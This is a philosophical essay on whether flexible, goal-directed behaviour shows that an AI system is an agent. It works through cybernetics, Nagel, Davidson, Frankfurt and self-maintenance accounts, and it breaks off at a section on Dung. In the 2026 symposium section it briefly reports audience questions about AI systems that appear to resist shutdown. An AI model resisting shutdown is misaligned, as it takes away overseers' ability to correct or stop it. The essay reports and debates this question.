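# Can flexible behaviour show that an AI system is an agent?

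## What it means to establish agency from behaviour alone

A robot vacuum cleaner that has learned the layout of a room will find another route if a chair blocks its usual path. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a machine is an agent, meaning a system that does things rather than one that things merely happen to. Some hold that any system that keeps reaching its goals as its surroundings change is an agent, whatever goes on inside it. Others require something more, such as intentions, representations of the world, a particular internal organisation or a living body, and for them the detour is at best a clue that the machine is an agent.

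What more would the vacuum cleaner need? Very little, according to Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher. They start from a motion-sensitive light switch, which can only set off a fixed response when something triggers it, and which has hardly any agency. Above the switch they set out capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser degree:

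- representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals
- attaching expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting one of them
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
- learning when an outcome differs from what it expected
- doing all this without outside control

Their "smart" vacuum cleaner builds a map by wandering at random, starts up now and then to check the dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level varies. They see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent", as long as people keep its limits in mind.

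The vacuum cleaner would not count as an agent by the standard of Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), who argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. The vacuum cleaner's route may be new, but its manufacturer chose the goal that the route serves. The two camps could agree about everything the machine does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

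Chai and Railton also compare the machine with a particle of dust that drafts blow around the room, perhaps along the same path. We could tell the two apart by moving the chair and seeing which still gets to the corner, or by opening the machine and finding the map.

### Two questions and two approaches

In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong separates two questions that philosophers usually conflate. The first, the problem of action, is when a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency and when it merely happens to the system. For example, a person who raises a hand in greeting is acting, but not if a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand rise. The second, the problem of agenthood, is whether the system is an agent at all. Hardly anyone doubts that healthy adult humans are agents, so philosophers of action have spent nearly all their effort on distinguishing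 human actions from mere movements.

That order of work does not work for machines. If the vacuum cleaner is not an agent, none of its movements is an action. We can still distinguish its trip to the corner from a skid on a wet tile, much as Wong distinguishes an output that a system produces through learning from one caused by a circuit glitch. But this distinction does not show that the system is active in any substantial way when it makes the trip or produces the learned output. A clock keeps time on some days and sticks on others, and few people would call it an agent when it works. Nor can we fully settle whether something is an agent before considering its actions, because that judgement requires some idea of what its actions would be.

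Wong then describes two approaches. In the architectural approach, which resembles a physiologist's, researchers pick systems they take to be clear cases of agents, study how those systems work, and extrapolate. Depending on where they start, they conclude that agency needs a faculty of reason, central control over the body's parts, or the self-maintaining organisation of a living thing. This approach risks chauvinism, because someone who studies only animals may well conclude that agents must be built like animals.

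The behavioural approach resembles that of a field biologist who meets an unknown species and cannot dissect it. The observer watches the system, interacts with it, and asks whether its behaviour is so flexible and adaptive that it can be explained only by treating the system as an agent. The risk is attributing agency where there is none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily attribute agency to animated two-dimensional shapes. Wong wants to combine the behavioural approach with examining the system's internals, arguing that people would stop attributing agency to a system if they looked inside and found nothing to support it.

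### What a system does and what it would do

The leading AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. In the passage that Wong quotes, each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. Wong complains that Russell and Norvig assume, without argument, that these systems are agents. The complaint is fair, but the function is useful whether or not the system that implements it is an agent.

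Such a function is a policy, the rule, written down or not, that determines what a system does from what it observes. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or that its outputs affect. For the vacuum cleaner, this includes the carpet, the chair and the person who moved the chair, and the policy turns bumps and dust readings into motor commands. Behavioural flexibility means changing what one does as the environment changes, so that one still reaches the same end. A system can do this without changing its policy. When the chair moves, the sensors give different readings, and the same rule produces a different route. The rule can depend on everything the machine has sensed so far, so even learning can fit inside one fixed policy.

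A goal is an end, such as the vacuum cleaner's clean floor, and goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised around reaching it. An intention is a state of being set on doing something or bringing something about, and it guides action. An observer can describe the vacuum cleaner's goal by watching it, whereas its intention, if it has one, is supposed to be something inside the machine. Philosophers dispute whether acting requires intentions, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that theories which begin from intentional action struggle to account for simpler kinds of action.

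Observers see only a small part of what any system can do, so claims about agency usually rest on dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do in given conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis rejects the obvious analysis, on which a thing is disposed at a time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus then. The analysis fails because a stimulus can itself remove the disposition, an objection Lewis credits to C. B. Martin. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's navigation program shuts down whenever someone touches the furniture. Until that moment the machine is disposed to find its way round obstacles, but anyone who moves a chair to check will see it fail.

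Behaviourism about agency is the view that whether a system is an agent depends only on what it does and would do, so two systems with the same policy are either both agents or both not. The view descends from a family of doctrines in psychology and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes these doctrines from merely insisting on behavioural evidence for any claim about a mind, which it finds hard to object to. Methodological behaviourism says psychologists should study behaviour and not the inner mind. Psychological behaviourism explains behaviour by the environment, with no ultimate appeal to mental events. Analytical behaviourism holds that saying someone believes something means saying how that person tends to behave in various situations. Behaviourism about agency is closest to the analytical kind.

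Because the view concerns what a system "would do", it avoids one common objection. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that observing behaviour is not enough, because one must also know a system's capacity to act under different conditions. A behaviourist can agree, since dispositions already cover those conditions. The paper also points out that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, but this counts against behaviourism only if the differences matter to agency, which is the point in dispute. The paper's example of a thermostat does not settle this, because a thermostat cannot evaluate alternatives but also behaves inflexibly. If someone holds a candle under it, it will let the room go cold. A behaviourist could refuse to call it an agent on that ground, without examining its internal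 workings. A harder case would be a system with rich, flexible behaviour whose internal workings seem wrong for an agent.

### Two claims about flexible behaviour

The statement that flexible behaviour shows agency can be a constitutive or an evidential claim. The constitutive claim is that agency consists in flexible behaviour, so there is nothing further to find. The evidential claim is that flexible behaviour is good evidence of agency, which may consist in something else. It is easy to move from one claim to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in the case of belief, it is a short and in some ways appealing step from saying that behaviour warrants the attribution to saying that believing consists in behaviour.

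Many AI researchers have taken that step. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, reports that work in AI often treats agency as simply the capacity to pursue and achieve goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) identifies agentic systems by four properties that an outsider could check at least roughly: they persist over time, run autonomously, pursue goals and work in open environments. But it stops short of that step, adding that the deeper difference from older software lies in how these systems produce their behaviour.

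The two claims fail in different ways. A single possible case of flexible behaviour without agency refutes the constitutive claim, even if nobody could ever build the system. The evidential claim tolerates exceptions, just as smoke remains good evidence of fire in a world with smoke machines. Its strength depends on a ratio. Let *A* stand for the system's being an agent and *F* for its behaving flexibly. Then

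$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(\neg A\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Observing flexible behaviour multiplies the odds that a system is an agent by the ratio of the behaviour's probability in an agent to its probability in a non-agent. If non-agents hardly ever behave flexibly, the evidence is strong. That condition may hold for animals but not for machines, because engineers can aim directly at flexible behaviour and may produce it without whatever accompanies it in animals. Estimating the ratio for machines also requires a way to identify non-agents other than by their behaviour, so anyone who claims that flexible behaviour is evidence of agency needs at least a partial account of what agency is.

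The constitutive claim avoids that problem but raises another. *Behaviourism, analytic* (Braddon-Mitchell 1998) describes Brad, who is quick to behave jealously. People naturally suppose that feeling jealous causes the behaviour. But if his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause that tendency, because nothing causes itself. Likewise, if the vacuum cleaner's goal of a clean floor is just a tendency to produce clean floors, the goal does not cause the tendency. A behaviourist may answer that we use "agent" to classify systems by what they can do, as we use "fragile" to classify glasses, and that explaining the causes is a job for engineers and chemists. That answer is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary idea that goals make things happen.

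It is also hard to infer goals one at a time from behaviour. Roderick Chisholm objected to analytical behaviourism on the grounds that any behavioural account of a belief has to mention a desire. Turning up at the dentist's at two o'clock shows a person's belief about the appointment only if they want to keep it. Likewise, a machine set to reach dust and one set only to avoid chairs might make the same turn in front of the same chair. It would take further tests, such as removing the dust, to tell them apart.

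### Three meanings of "inner state"

People who want to look inside a system are not all looking for the same thing. An inner state is a state inside the system that is said to explain its behaviour. In the weakest sense, any internal cause counts, such as the charge in a battery, and even the light switch has something like this. Behaviourists can accept that such states exist. B. F. Skinner, for example, accepted that inner activity occurs but objected to using it to explain behaviour.

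A robot vacuum cleaner's map of a room represents where the walls are and steers the wheels accordingly, and another machine could store the same map in different hardware. Beliefs, goals and intentions are usually supposed to be inner states of this representational or functional kind. Instrumentalists hold that having such states just means behaving in a certain pattern, while realists require internal structures that represent things. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea calls the purely behavioural pattern "outcome-directedness" and keeps "goal-directedness" for systems with real internal representations, which is narrower than the usual sense. Shea also points out that an agent's pursuits have to be coherent, a requirement that realists tend to leave out. A vacuum cleaner that collected dust in the morning and blew it back out in the afternoon might have excellent maps and faultless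 plans for each task, yet it would keep undoing its own work. Realists have to add coherence as a separate requirement, whereas instrumentalists already attribute goals only where behaviour forms a coherent pattern.

Chai and Railton follow the standard distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of sights and pains, and access consciousness, the capacity to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. Access consciousness is defined by its function, as maps and beliefs are, so only phenomenal consciousness is a further kind of inner state. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have it, though they admit that very little is understood about it. The vacuum cleaner therefore has internal states that cause its behaviour, and these include representations if it really does steer by a map, but it probably has no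 phenomenal consciousness.

### The dispute in 2026

People often confuse these meanings when they argue publicly about AI agents. *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, an article in the magazine Noema, says that people arguing about Moltbook, a website for posts by AI agents, focused less on what the machines were doing than on whether they had a human-like mind. Specialists are divided too. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises a symposium on agency in philosophy and AI that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held on 22 May 2026. One panel asked whether agency requires consciousness or whether behavioural properties suffice. Another asked whether observed behaviour is enough to attribute agency to a system or whether access to its internal states is required.

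Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of degree and counted behavioural flexibility, goal-directedness and long-term planning among its indicators. She held that the forms of agency relevant to safety and governance do not require consciousness. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi answered that language models, which learn statistical patterns in text, have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their resemblance to agents is no evidence that they do. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI, thought that neither behaviour nor access to a system's internal workings could establish agency, because artefacts get their purposes from the people who make them.

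Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed that people stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished minimal agency, which requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. This would resolve part of the disagreement, since Maharaj could be right about minimal agency and Hattiangadi about intentional agency. It would not answer Xabier Barandiaran's objection that agents must actively maintain themselves and that current AI systems do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the account he and two colleagues published in 2009 requires a metabolism, so artificial systems lack even minimal agency under it.

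Audience members asked about AI systems that appear to resist shutdown. Some participants thought this might be a sign of emerging agency. Others replied that behaviour alone does not justify attributing desires or intentions to a machine.

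## The target-seeking torpedo and purpose defined by adjustment

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the three argued that some machines are purposeful in their own right, and gave the example of a torpedo that steers itself towards its target.

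Their method was to study what an object does to its surroundings and what its surroundings do to it, leaving out how it is built. They counted as behaviour any change in an object that someone could detect from outside, which covers a rolling stone as well as a hunting cat. To make the term useful they divided it up, each step splitting one class from the step before:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object is the source of the energy for it, and *passive* if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a stone or a bird soars on the wind.
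- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final state in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it along the way.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it anticipates where the goal will be. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place the mouse is heading for.

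The correction along the way is negative feedback. Suppose a torpedo steers by the noise of a ship's engines, and let *e* be the angle between its course and the direction of the noise. A simple rule turns the torpedo against the error, at a rate proportional to it. For a distant, stationary ship this gives

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-k\,e,\qquad k>0$$

As the torpedo turns toward the ship, the error shrinks and the torpedo turns less and less. If the ship changes course, a new error appears and the torpedo corrects it by the same rule. But a torpedo that responds too late and too strongly will swing past the right course, then swing back further, and may miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have a diseased cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

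This account does not require the torpedo to want or believe anything. The three did start from human experience. A person who lifts a glass chooses the purpose but not the contraction of each muscle, and they took that purpose to be a physiological fact. They carried over only the pattern of correction to machines. Many machines lack it. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final state, and a gun can be fired at random as well as at a target. The torpedo, by contrast, corrects its course toward a target as part of how it works.

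The method forbids looking inside a system, but feedback can still count as a feature of behaviour as long as the observer is allowed to interfere. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that a snake's strike at a frog probably involves no feedback, because nerve signals would not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. That reason depends on the snake's insides, but an observer could test the same claim by moving the frog in mid-strike and watching whether the snake misses.

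### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed. Hardly anyone thinks the ball is aiming for the bottom, so a definition of purpose should exclude it for a good reason.

The mathematics of feedback does not exclude it. Near the bottom of a bowl of radius *R*, a ball of mass *m* at a small sideways distance *x* from the centre obeys, if we ignore its spin,

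$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-\frac{mg}{R}\,x-c\,\frac{dx}{dt}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *c* measures friction. The further the ball is from the centre, the harder gravity pushes it back. A motor that measured *x* and pushed in proportion to it would produce an equation of the same form, and someone who saw only the ball's path could not tell which was at work.

The 1943 classification does exclude the ball, but at an earlier step. The energy of the ball's motion comes from whoever lifted it, so its behaviour is passive, and only active behaviour can be purposeful. This is a poor reason to exclude it, because the source of something's energy seems to have little to do with whether it is adjusting to a goal. A vulture soaring towards a carcass is also passive by this test, yet it corrects its course just as a torpedo does.

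Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a better reason, based on a relation he called directive correlation. At any moment, many combinations of ship position and rudder setting are possible, but only matching ones lead to a hit. If the captain turns the ship, the turn changes the ship's later position and, through the ship's noise, the torpedo's rudder setting. The rudder is directively correlated with the ship's position if, over a range of such earlier events, the two change together in a way that still produces a hit. The ball fails this test because its position on the slope fixes the force on it, so it has no pair of variables that could have been mismatched.

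R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) asked for less. Let *s* be the initial state of a system, *f* the conditions it meets and Γ the goal. Braithwaite called the set of conditions under which the system still reaches the goal its variancy:

$$V(s)=\{f : \text{a system starting in } s \text{ and meeting } f \text{ reaches } \Gamma\}$$

Behaviour is plastic if the same end can come about by more than one causal route. The ball's behaviour is plastic because it reaches the bottom whether we leave it alone, nudge it or blow on it. A definition that relies on plasticity alone therefore has to include the ball.

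### Nagel's independent variables

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel used two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines without mentioning goals. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, when disturbed within a certain range, it compensates and stays on course for the outcome. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that changes with the blood's water content.

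Nagel saw that almost anything that settles into equilibrium is plastic and persistent, so these two properties alone can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others. He therefore added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. He did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau tries several readings in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, but the ball, or something very like it, keeps qualifying as goal-directed.

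If any two independent variables are enough for a system to have a goal, a ball in a bowl does not qualify. But it does if the bowl floats on a pond, because the waves add a second variable. Bedau thinks, surely rightly, that rocking a bowl does not give the ball a goal. Suppose instead that the system needs two independent forces that restore it, like the kidneys and the muscles. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath then qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

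The more natural reading is that the disturbance and the response must be independent of each other. When someone pushes the ball aside, its new position fixes the force that returns it, so the two are not independent. But they are not independent in a healthy mammal either, because a regulating system works by matching its response to the disturbance. Nagel answered that we should set aside the matching that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so control its speed. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. The link between them therefore comes from the way someone has connected the parts, and not from the laws of nature alone.

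Bedau replies that we can dismantle a bowl too. If we slice off its sides, gravity no longer returns the ball to its original position. The match between push and return therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as on natural law, just as it did in the steam engine. This reply seems to succeed. It also weakens Sommerhoff's exclusion, since whether position and force can vary independently depends on whether we treat the bowl's shape as fixed. Complexity does not distinguish goal-directed systems either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet, with a rubber band whose length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and this system is no more goal-directed than a simple pendulum.

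Bedau proposes that a ball in a bowl has no goal because its behaviour has no value for anyone. If a creature had a ball-and-bowl organ that helped it balance, the same rolling would serve a goal. This would be a problem for behaviourism about agency, at least where agency requires goals, because two balls could have the same behaviour and dispositions while only one had a goal. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because the creature was already a goal-directed system and Bedau describes the organ as part of such a system. A torpedo that circled back and sank the submarine that fired it would still steer as well as ever, though it would benefit nobody aboard.

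Nagel was less sure of the boundary between goal-directed systems and others than his critics sometimes suggest. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes him recalling that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He thought it at least an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis in how systems are organised. Daniel Dennett later proposed attributing goals to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well.

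### Purposes everywhere

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition of purpose given by Rosenblueth and colleagues covers almost anything. Any process that ends does so in some definite relation to another object. A car that runs out of petrol beside a church, for example, has supplied its own energy and reached a final state next to a building, and the definition doesn't rule out calling the church its goal. The phrase "may be interpreted" makes the definition even looser, because an imaginative observer can interpret a great many processes as directed at a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague.

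Their narrower class of teleological behaviour answers the example of the car. The car would still have stopped where it did if the church had been a mile further on, whereas a torpedo turns when the ship turns. Taylor might add that the purposes machines are designed for belong to the people who design them. According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered this in a 1950 paper by pointing out that a weapon could be organised so as to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Its behaviour would then be directed at something nobody had chosen. So a designer's intentions do not determine the goal of a machine's behaviour, though this does not show that the machine has a purpose in the sense that the designer does.

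The narrower class still includes a ball in a bowl. If the bowl tilts, the ball rolls to the new lowest point, much as the torpedo follows the ship. Taylor's objection therefore fails for the more far-fetched cases but still has some force for systems that settle into equilibrium.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty, which is that the goal object may be missing. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole looks as purposeful as any. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a relation to another object and require signals from that object, and here there is no mouse to send them. Braithwaite's definition also fails to count the cat's behaviour as purposeful if it includes only routes that end in success.

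To repair the account, a behaviourist can legitimately appeal to the cat's disposition to chase and catch a mouse if one appeared, even if the mouse ran. But Tugby points out that, as with other dispositions, the test can remove the disposition it tests for. If the owner produces some salmon the moment a mouse appears, the cat loses interest in the mouse. We could stipulate that the cat keeps the relevant psychological properties until the chase is over, as David Lewis's repair for dispositions suggests, but then we are relying on inner states to say which dispositions matter.

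Defining purpose by adjustment also produces too many goals. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one turned up, yet it is not crouching for cream, and the definition does not explain why. Tugby borrows another case from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey tries to kill its victims but systematically misjudges its strike and only wounds them. Everything it does, and would do, suggests that it aims to wound. We could exclude such cases by asking what would happen without obstacles, but if an obstacle is just whatever prevents success, we have said only that the bird would succeed unless something stopped it.

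A torpedo fired into an empty sea has no ship to be related to, but it would still steer towards a certain kind of sound, as a towed noisemaker would show. Its makers wanted it to hit ships, but for a machine this simple there may be no further fact about whether it is "really" after ships. A cat hunting a mouse that isn't there is a harder case, because most of us think there is a fact about what the cat is after. A behaviourist can therefore accept a vague goal more comfortably for the torpedo than for the cat. Some philosophers would locate the cat's goal in an internal representation, which can exist without any mouse. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have representations. He suggests instead that goal-directedness may be a real property of a system that explains what the system would do, rather than consisting in it.

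### Goal-directedness by degrees

Later writers have mostly kept plasticity and persistence and worried less about a sharp boundary. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain both by a large external structure, or field, that guides a smaller thing inside it. The sound spreading from a ship is such a field. Wherever the torpedo starts, and wherever a current pushes it, the sound can redirect it. The Milky Way likewise guides a dung beetle as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from rivals. The beetle's internal machinery matters, but the beetle also needs the sky to steer.

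This account places much of goal-directedness outside the system, where an observer can find it. But gravity is also a field, and it guides the ball, so the account seems to count the ball as goal-directed. McShea (2016) suggests a possible reply in *Freedom and purpose in biology*. On his view, goal-directed behaviour arises when a thing is partly directed by a field and partly free to wander under local influences. A ball in a smooth bowl hardly wanders, so it would be at most a marginal case. The empty mousehole is difficult for the theory to explain, unless the smell of an earlier mouse remains.

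Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, applies a similar idea to agency itself. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), he treats agency as a property we can observe in how a whole organism uses the opportunities and copes with the obstacles around it. A biologist does not have to find an intention or a representation inside the organism first. An organism has a repertoire of possible responses and tends to produce those that serve its goals in the conditions it meets. The ball seems to have only one response, rolling downhill, and this is a more relevant reason for excluding it than its energy supply. Still, we could describe rolling left and rolling right as two responses, and the torpedo's rudder does not obviously offer many more.

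In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations into a smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. He accepted that a ball in a valley qualifies, though weakly. Billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and neither does a satellite, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a push. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because the robot lifts the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

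Flint counted some optimising systems, such as a growing tree, as non-agents. His definition of an optimising system also seems to cover a metal bar whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. But he also asked how easily one could give a system a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else and overcome obstacles on the way. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape or tilt the valley to change where the ball comes to rest.

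## The walking spider and whether acting requires an intention

None of these definitions of purpose mentions intention. Philosophers of action, by contrast, have usually started with what people do intentionally and extended their accounts of action from there. On the theory that became standard, the torpedo does not act, however well it steers, because nothing in it amounts to a reason.

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. If we ask a man why he is pumping water, he might give the reason "to fill the tank." The question still applies if he answers "no particular reason," but not if he says he didn't know he was pumping. Nor does it apply if a noise made him jump, because he can give a cause of the jump but no reason for it.

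In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson added that a person acts for a reason only if a desire and a belief that together favour the action also cause it. Someone can have a reason to go to the kitchen, and go there, without going for that reason. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of someone who turns on a light to get to the fridge, because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in the kitchen.

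People also do things they don't intend, and Davidson could allow for this. Suppose a woman tips away her coffee because she takes it for tea. She doesn't intend to tip away coffee, but she does intend to tip away what is in the cup. These are two descriptions of the same movement, and she is its agent because she intends it under one of them. If the coffee spills because someone jogs her elbow, she doesn't intend the movement under any description, and the spill is something that happens to her.

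A machine could in principle meet this standard. Wilson and colleagues describe a program that navigates a simple maze using two sets of probabilities, one representing how things are and the other representing its preferred observations. Together these determine its moves, much as belief and desire determine action in Davidson's theory. Davidson's own standard was stricter, since he denied that animals without language have beliefs.

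Davidson also found a problem with his own account. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement and gave him a reason for it, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson said that the belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

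### The spider and the boy with the strings

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a person who acts is guiding the movement as it happens, and that philosophers should stop looking to what came before a movement to tell whether it is an action. The climber's thoughts set off the slip, but he does not guide it. A person can also guide a movement without interfering with it. Frankfurt's driver lets a car coast downhill, content with its speed and direction, and still guides it because he would brake or steer if he had to.

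Other animals can guide their movements, as humans do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Frankfurt's point, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements have an aim for the spider. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the legs would move, but the spider wouldn't be walking. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists between a person who raises an arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts. If he is right, we can't explain the contrast by anything that spiders lack, such as the capacity to form intentions or weigh reasons.

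One way to defend Davidson is to argue that spiders do have intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a philosophy lecture, raises this possibility and points to research on spider cognition. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, for instance, survey a route and then take a detour that hides their prey from view, which looks much like carrying out a plan. But Frankfurt could make the same argument with a simpler animal. The other defence is that the two contrasts differ, and that the spider acts only in some thinner sense. This is harder to refute, but the standard theory then gives no account of the thinner sense, which may be the only one that applies to machines.

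Frankfurt did not think flexible adjustment was enough. The pupil of an eye widens as the light fades and narrows as it returns, so it compensates for changes much as a torpedo does. But a mechanism inside the person guides the pupil, rather than the person. An observer can tell the walking spider from the puppet by cutting the strings. The pupil and the mechanism are in the same body, so no such simple test shows whether the person or only a part of the person guides the movement.

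The best a behaviourist can do is probably to look at how the movement fits in with everything else the creature does. A spider may stop walking when a wasp lands in front of it, or turn aside for prey, but a person's pupil narrows in bright light almost regardless of what the person is trying to do. So we might count a movement as the whole creature's to the extent that the creature adjusts it to whatever else it is doing. The torpedo is too simple for this test. It does almost nothing but steer, so there is little difference between saying that the torpedo guides itself and saying that a mechanism in it does.

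### Swimming cells and jiggling feet

Tyler Burge extended the argument to single cells in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009). A paramecium swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs in a coordinated rhythm. Burge counts this as agency because the behaviour comes from the whole organism and serves its needs, although he does not think the cell perceives or represents anything. Drifting in a current does not count, because the cell does not produce that movement.

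Helen Steward found counterexamples in human beings. People jiggle a foot, twist a ring or shift in a chair without intending to and often without noticing, so they would answer Anscombe's question with "I didn't know I was". Steward calls these sub-intentional actions, a term she took from Brian O'Shaughnessy. She thinks philosophers put too much of the mind into action when they explain jiggling by a faint desire to relieve some tension and a belief that jiggling will help. The theory does seem to be our only reason to believe in these states. Jiggling still differs from a tremor because people can usually stop when they notice it.

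Frankfurt, Burge and Steward do not require an intention for action, but none of them thinks flexible behaviour is enough. They still require the creature as a whole to guide or coordinate the movement, which is a condition on how the creature works inside. This condition is much weaker than Davidson's, and a machine might meet it. In later work, Steward requires more, including some kind of subjective point of view, which a paramecium probably lacks.

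### Norms of self-maintenance

The spider's walk may take it to food, and some philosophers think agency requires this connection with staying alive. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde define an agent as a system that regulates its interactions with its environment and thereby helps to keep itself in existence. It must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms that determine what counts as going well or badly for it.

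*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) explains that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all these conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. This makes sugar good for it and poison bad, whatever any observer thinks, and it swims accordingly. A torpedo, by contrast, succeeds by blowing itself up. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) describes systems that maintain themselves as having goals in place of equilibria. A ball has an equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, but it would still be a ball anywhere else.

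Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must mark its own boundary. If an observer has to draw the boundary around a robot, they reason, the observer is an agent too, so someone must then draw a boundary around the observer, and so on without end. This argument shows at most that some agents must mark their own boundaries, which leaves open whether the robot must.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* takes the 2009 definition to require a metabolism, but Barandiaran and colleagues say that non-living systems could have the organisation they describe. Barandiaran and Almendros extend the definition to habits. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because writing well helps to sustain that identity. The extension is useful for cases like a hunger strike, in which a person acts against her metabolism for a cause. It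 would also allow, in principle, a machine whose habits sustained themselves to count as an agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros find none of this in language models. People and outside tools keep a model in existence, and it isn't clear what the individual would be: the network's fixed operations, the text passing through them, or the hardware. The norms also come from outside. Engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces, and answering badly doesn't threaten the model's existence. A model also produces output only when prompted, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that it becomes more of a source of its own activity once engineers add memory, tools and planning.

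One of their supporting claims, that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, is now out of date. In an experiment by Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a coding agent changed its approach after failures without anyone stepping in. Perhaps an error message counts as a prompt, but by that standard the edge of the table is also a prompt for a spider.

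Their other two complaints, about individuality and norms, are not about behaviour, so better behaviour cannot answer them. A bacterium dies if it finds no sugar, which is a good reason to think it has something like interests. It is less clear why something must have interests in order to act. Training gave the model its norms, but natural selection shaped the bacterium's, and we don't usually say that a creature must be the source of its aims in order to act.

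### Agency in several dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), thinks that no single condition is enough and describes each system by a profile of five:

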